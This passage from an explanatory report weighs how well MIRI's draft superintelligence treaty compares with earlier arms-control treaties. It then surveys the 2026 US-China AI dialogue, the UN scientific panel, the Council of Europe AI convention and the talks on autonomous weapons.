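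The nuclear comparison is weaker for what happens inside a data center. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, but the same chips can run a permitted chatbot or train a forbidden model. A thief can also copy a finished model onto a few drives, which is impossible with a warhead. The nuclear treaty has also succeeded only in part. India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without ever joining, and North Korea built them after leaving. The world has survived those failures so far, but MIRI's researchers think a single failure with superintelligence could be fatal.

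The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a problem closer to AI's, since ordinary factories use many of the same chemicals as weapons makers. Its inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but international investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. Inspectors are much better at confirming what a country declares than at finding what it hides. Any member can request a surprise inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Convention's executive council vote to stop it. This rule is stronger than the consensus rule in MIRI's draft, though no country has ever requested such an inspection.

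Biological weapons are the better comparison for the ban on research. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection body, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining. Like research on algorithms, laboratory work is small in scale and easy to disguise. These precedents support the limits on large data centres far better than the ban on research.

### What governments have agreed to do

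In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments planned another exchange by November, but neither accepted a limit on its developers. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which is closer to a red line but is a political statement without inspections. The dialogue still matters for any treaty on superintelligence, because MIRI's draft could not work without both countries. At the UN Security Council, also in September 2026, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation, according to CNews.

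The UN's scientific panel has 40 members, who assess evidence but may not prescribe policy. Governments discuss its work at an annual Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can impose obligations on states.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on the subject. Countries that ratify it must assess and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but the decision is theirs. The convention exempts national defence and most research and development, so a company could train a superintelligence without anyone breaching the convention. The United States signed on the first day, but signing alone does not bind it to these duties.

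Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, show how hard it would be to negotiate a superintelligence treaty. Guterres wanted negotiations on binding rules for these weapons to begin in 2026. At a conference in Geneva in November, nearly 100 countries supported adopting such rules quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel objected, and the conference needed every country's agreement, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The countries settled for two more years of work on a possible accord, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A group of willing states could negotiate elsewhere, as one did in 1997 to ban landmines. The landmine treaty protects people in member countries even though the United States, Russia and China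 stayed out, but a superintelligence treaty without the United States and China would leave most frontier developers free to continue.
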